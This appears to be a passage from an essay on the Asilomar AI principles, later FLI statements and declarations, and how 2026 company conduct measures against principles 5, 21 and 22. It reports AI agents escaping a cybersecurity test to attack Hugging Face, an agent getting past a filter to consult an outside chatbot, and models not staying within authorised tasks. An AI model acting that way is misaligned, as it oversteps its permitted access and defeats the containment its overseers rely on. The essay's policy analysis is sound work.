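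FLI's format has lasted better than the longer-term section of its principles. Blue and Hogan, who consider the principles harmful, still grant them an "agenda-setting role" for later frameworks. In April 2026 more than 100 experts met at Asilomar to discuss AI in nuclear and biological security, and the organisers again published a list named after the place. Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026) state in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* that the conference secretariat adopted the list "on the basis of deliberations". This procedure gives a minority of participants no veto, whereas FLI's 90 per cent rule did.

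FLI was early and well known, and it probably helped make lists of principles fashionable. The studies do not support the stronger claim that it shaped the content of later lists.

### Principles without a profession

The 84 documents may also agree less than they appear to. Jobin and colleagues found that the many documents recommending transparency differed on what developers should disclose. Some recommended disclosing the source code, others a system's limitations, its use of data or merely the fact that it used AI. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations mostly proposed audits, while companies mostly proposed technical solutions. Thirteen documents did not specify their intended audience.

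Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argued that such agreement was no cause for celebration. He granted that principles had worked in medicine, where students learn them and ethics committees apply them, but argued that AI development lacked the conditions that made this possible. Doctors have a patient whose interests come first, whereas an AI developer answers to an employer, and the person whom the system judges may be neither its user nor its buyer. Medicine has also spent centuries working out what a good doctor does, while AI developers come from many disciplines with no shared tradition. Finally, doctors have review boards and precedents for applying general duties to particular cases, and can lose their licence if they violate those duties.

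He argued that in these conditions, words like "fairness" and "dignity" "hide points of political and ethical conflict", which each developer then settles privately. Public declarations of principle can also give politicians a reason not to regulate.

Experimental evidence supports the same conclusion. *Ethics of AI* (2021), a literature review, cites a study of the code of ethics of the ACM, the American computing society. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers a series of ethical dilemmas from the workplace. Participants who were told to consider the ACM code decided no differently from the rest. They were answering a questionnaire rather than making real decisions at work, but it would be surprising if the code had much effect under pressure from a manager or a deadline when it had none in the study.

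*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) offers a partial reply by proposing that a company treat its declared principles as a "North Star" and have internal auditors check each system against them before release. The auditors would ask how the system might fail to meet each principle and what would follow if it did. This gives a vague principle a definite meaning, at least within that company.

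For principle 7, on finding out why a system caused harm, auditors could take 20 known failures and see how many the engineers can explain. If they can explain 12, the company has a figure to improve on. Principle 21, on matching safety efforts to a risk's "expected impact", is less suitable for an audit because auditors would have to rely on the company's own estimate of that impact. An internal audit also depends on the employer not changing the principles. In 2018, after its staff protested against a military contract, Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons. It removed the list in February 2025.

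Mittelstadt's own history of medicine supports another reply, that AI's principles may simply be at an early stage. The American Medical Association wrote its first code in 1847, long before most of the institutions and rules that now enforce medical ethics existed. But he also notes that scandals drove many of the improvements. The Nuremberg Code followed the experiments of Nazi doctors, and American rules on research followed the Tuskegee study, in which doctors left syphilis untreated to observe its effects. Developers can learn this way from a biased hiring program, but no one could learn from human extinction, so people who fear it cannot recommend waiting for a disaster to prompt better rules.

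### FLI's turn to prohibition

FLI held a third conference, "Beneficial AGI" (artificial general intelligence), in Puerto Rico in January 2019. The organisers explained that many other groups now worked on present and near-future AI, so they wanted to look further ahead. This left more time for superintelligence, which had previously been limited to one afternoon between discussions of jobs and law. The organisers kept the word "beneficial", but they seem to have published no new letter or list of principles.

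In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, FLI published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter quoted principle 20, which calls for "commensurate care and resources", and stated that such planning and management "is not happening". It said laboratories were in "an out-of-control race" and demanded a six-month pause, which governments should impose if companies refused.

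FLI was now using one of its own principles, Principle 20, to accuse developers. The principle could barely support the charge, since any company could answer that its care was commensurate. The letter therefore had to supply its own standard by objecting that developers were building systems that nobody, including the developers themselves, could understand or reliably control.

More than 31,000 people signed the pause letter, but no leading laboratory paused. Blue and Hogan compare FLI with the biologists who stopped their experiments in the 1970s and then met to write rules. FLI met first and called for a moratorium six years later. The biologists also proposed to stop their own work, whereas few of the best-known people behind the pause letter were training models larger than GPT-4. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues objected that phrases such as "powerful digital minds" exaggerated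 what the systems could do and drew attention away from the companies responsible for them. Tegmark told *MIT Technology Review* that part of the aim was to make public discussion of existential risk possible, which is close to what the 2015 letter had done among researchers.

In 2025, FLI followed with its one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists and the public are satisfied. FLI's pages have shown as many as 134,015 signatures, more than 20 times the number on the Asilomar principles. Because anybody could sign, the total is a better measure of public support than of expert opinion.

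The next text began at a meeting in New Orleans in late January 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), and came out that March. It has 33 principles under five headings, and several are recognisable revisions of the 2017 principles.

| Subject | Asilomar principles, 2017 | Pro-Human AI Declaration, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | People should be able to learn why a system caused it | They should also be able to learn who is responsible |
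| Liberty | AI must not "unreasonably" curtail it | AI must not curtail it |
| Personal data | People control the data they generate | People also have rights over what others infer about them |
| Self-improvement | Strict controls on systems designed for it | Nobody may design a system that can improve itself autonomously |
| Superintelligence | Only for the benefit of all humanity | Prohibited until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it |

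The changes on liberty and personal data meet two of the objections that German critics raised in 2018, though the drafters may not have read them. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) also includes criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm, and outside review of some systems before development begins. It rejects "industry self-regulation".

Some of it is as vague as anything from Asilomar, such as the calls for AI to be free from "perverse private or authoritarian interests" and to solve "real problems". These phrases again help people who would otherwise disagree to agree, though the disagreement is now political. The signers include Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American federation of trade unions, supported only "the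 spirit" of the principles and issued a separate statement refusing to concede that AI adoption was inevitable.

FLI had also changed its audience. In 2017 it sought agreement from 90 per cent of the people it had invited to a conference. In 2026 the declaration's website cited a poll of 1,004 likely American voters, 80 per cent of whom chose human control with strong oversight over fast and lightly regulated AI. That choice strongly favoured the campaigners' position, and few respondents had probably considered the drawbacks of oversight. Dawn (2026) reported that FLI was spending $8 million on advertisements in five states, and that leading figures in Silicon Valley and the White House dismissed its efforts as "AI doomerism".

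### Who signed the later texts

The names of company heads show how much support the change lost. The table includes only people identified as signers in the lists or official accounts.

| Text | What it would require of AI companies | Company heads among the signers |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, January 2015 | Nothing definite | Demis Hassabis (DeepMind), Elon Musk (Tesla, SpaceX), Jensen Huang (Nvidia) |
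| Asilomar principles, 2017 | Precautions in proportion to the risk | Hassabis, Musk |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | No training of larger models for six months | Musk |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Nothing definite | Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | No development of superintelligence | None among the names in FLI's announcement |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, 2026 | Prohibitions, outside review, liability | Mustafa Suleyman (Microsoft AI) |

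The extinction statement came from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, rather than from FLI, and was published two months after the pause letter. The heads of three leading laboratories signed it, agreeing that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority". Its wording was far blunter about the danger than the 2015 letter's, so by 2023 alarming language was no longer what kept these leaders from signing FLI's texts. More likely, they declined because the texts demanded that they stop something.

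Musk signed the pause letter while he was setting up an AI company, xAI, which had no model near the size of GPT-4, so a pause would have held back his rivals more than him. Suleyman, one of the DeepMind founders who signed in 2015, moved to Microsoft in 2024 and announced a "superintelligence team" there in November 2025. A few months later he signed a declaration that would prohibit superintelligence for the time being. He says he wants to build a "humanist" superintelligence that stays under human control, and he might argue that the prohibition would not apply to one that met the declaration's conditions. But the prohibition would last until scientists and the public agreed that those conditions had been met, and they have not yet agreed.

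There was more continuity among scientists. Yoshua Bengio signed all six texts. Geoffrey Hinton signed the 2015 letter, the extinction statement and the Statement on Superintelligence. According to the Future of Life Institute, other early signers of the Statement on Superintelligence included five Nobel laureates, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and a former president of Ireland.

FLI's founders do not seem to have publicly called the consensus approach a mistake, and the institute still writes that the Asilomar principles "serve to guide our work on AI". But the founders' later positions are hard to reconcile with that approach. In 2018 Anthony Aguirre called California's endorsement of the principles a "historic step". In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, he argued that people should not build artificial general intelligence or superintelligence for now, and proposed legal limits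 on the computing power used for AI. In February 2026, after the American Department of War had issued an ultimatum over AI, Tegmark said that people's safety "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy", but companies had treated the Asilomar principles as, at most, material for such policies.

FLI has also pressed for binding rules on autonomous weapons, the subject of principle 18. In September 2026 it co-sponsored a forum in New York where ministers and United Nations officials called on governments to begin negotiating a treaty on these weapons that November.

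### Principle 5 and the race

By 2026 developers were doing several of the things the principles were meant to govern. Companies had not signed the principles, and Anthropic did not exist in 2017, so nobody can accuse a company of breaking its word. One can still ask whether the wording rules out a company's conduct.

Under Principle 5, teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety standards. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions its models require. Anthropic had pledged in the old version to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. The news outlet Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, and would publish safety roadmaps and risk reports instead.

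This looks very much like the behaviour that principle 5 was written to prevent. The new policy keeps the pause for when the company has a long lead and competition matters least. The pledge lapses in a close race, when developers are most tempted to skip tests. Anthropic could reply that if it stopped alone, less careful companies would take the lead and nobody would be safer. That is a serious argument, but the same reasoning makes skipping tests the better choice for each company when no one can check on the others.

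The wording doesn't clearly make the change a breach, though. The standard was Anthropic's own, and a company that openly rewrites its standard has not cut corners on it. The duty to cooperate fits the case a little better, because Anthropic acted alone. But principle 5 doesn't specify how much cooperation is enough, and the large developers had already founded a joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023.

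Seven months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed something closer to principle 5. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would match that commitment and that Musk posted "Dario is right".

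Outside evaluators matter because they could let each company see whether its rivals really test. Nobody made a comparable commitment to coordinate on pace, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied a few days later that the industry did not need to slow down. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Zuckerberg's position does not breach principle 5 either, because a company can refuse to slow down and still claim that it does not cut corners.

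### Principle 21 and the pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in another training run got past a filter and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training and testing in which its most capable models use tools. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised tasks. Anthropic, whose own models had breached three organisations during tests,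 suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

Principle 21 calls for planning and mitigation in proportion to the risk. The pauses were mitigation efforts more demanding than anything the principles specify. OpenAI set itself the condition that it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, but it alone decides when that condition is met.

The argument that OpenAI breached principle 21 rests on the word "planning". A company that had planned well for dangerous agents would not first learn of their abilities from an attack on another company's computers, and a second failure came less than a month after OpenAI had restarted its largest run. But principle 21 does not require success, and OpenAI could say that it had planned in proportion to what it expected at the time. Principle 6, under which AI systems should be "safe and secure" throughout their "operational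 lifetime", applies much more clearly to the July attack, because agents that break into another company are not secure on any reading. OpenAI's only defence would be that a test is not part of a system's operational lifetime.

A developer's own forecasts provide a stricter test of principle 21. Amodei told Axios in September 2025 that he saw a 25 per cent chance of AI going "really, really badly". Suppose that one in ten of those outcomes would kill everyone. With about 8 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is

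0.25 × 0.1 × 8 billion = 200 million

Governments deciding whether to make a road safer value preventing a death at far more than $1,000. Even at $1,000 for each expected death, a commensurate effort would cost $200 billion, far more than Anthropic earns in a year. A critic could conclude that every company whose leaders believe such figures breaches principle 21 by carrying on. The wording supports that reading, but it also supports a company's answer that the principle does not put a price on an expected death and that society as a whole should pay for reducing the risk.

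### Principle 22 and automated research

Principle 22 requires "strict" controls on systems "designed to" improve themselves repeatedly. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The figure is uncertain because it is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

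Whether this is recursive self-improvement depends on how much of the work people still do. OpenAI says that "people still set our research priorities", and the news site Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. The remaining human work limits the speed of research, which increases more and more steeply as that work shrinks. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, a 100-day project would take 74 days, making research about 35 per cent faster. If AI did 90 per cent, the project would take 10 days and research would be ten times as fast.

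A company can therefore say that its present systems fall outside principle 22, because engineers are still in charge of each round. Amodei has made that defence harder by writing that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". OpenAI's 2028 target of an automated AI researcher makes it harder still, because the makers of such a system could hardly deny that they had designed it to improve AI.

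If the systems do fall under principle 22, compliance depends on whether their controls are strict. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the outside world, but were isolated from neither. The attack did not breach principle 22, because the agents were taking a cybersecurity test and were not improving themselves. But it is good evidence that one of the leading developers could not yet reliably contain its agents when it set its goal of automating research. A developer that built an automated researcher with similar controls would breach principle 22 on any ordinary meaning of "strict".

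The 2026 declaration closes part of this gap by ruling out systems that can "autonomously self-improve". But a company that has one engineer approve each new version could still say that its system does not improve itself autonomously.
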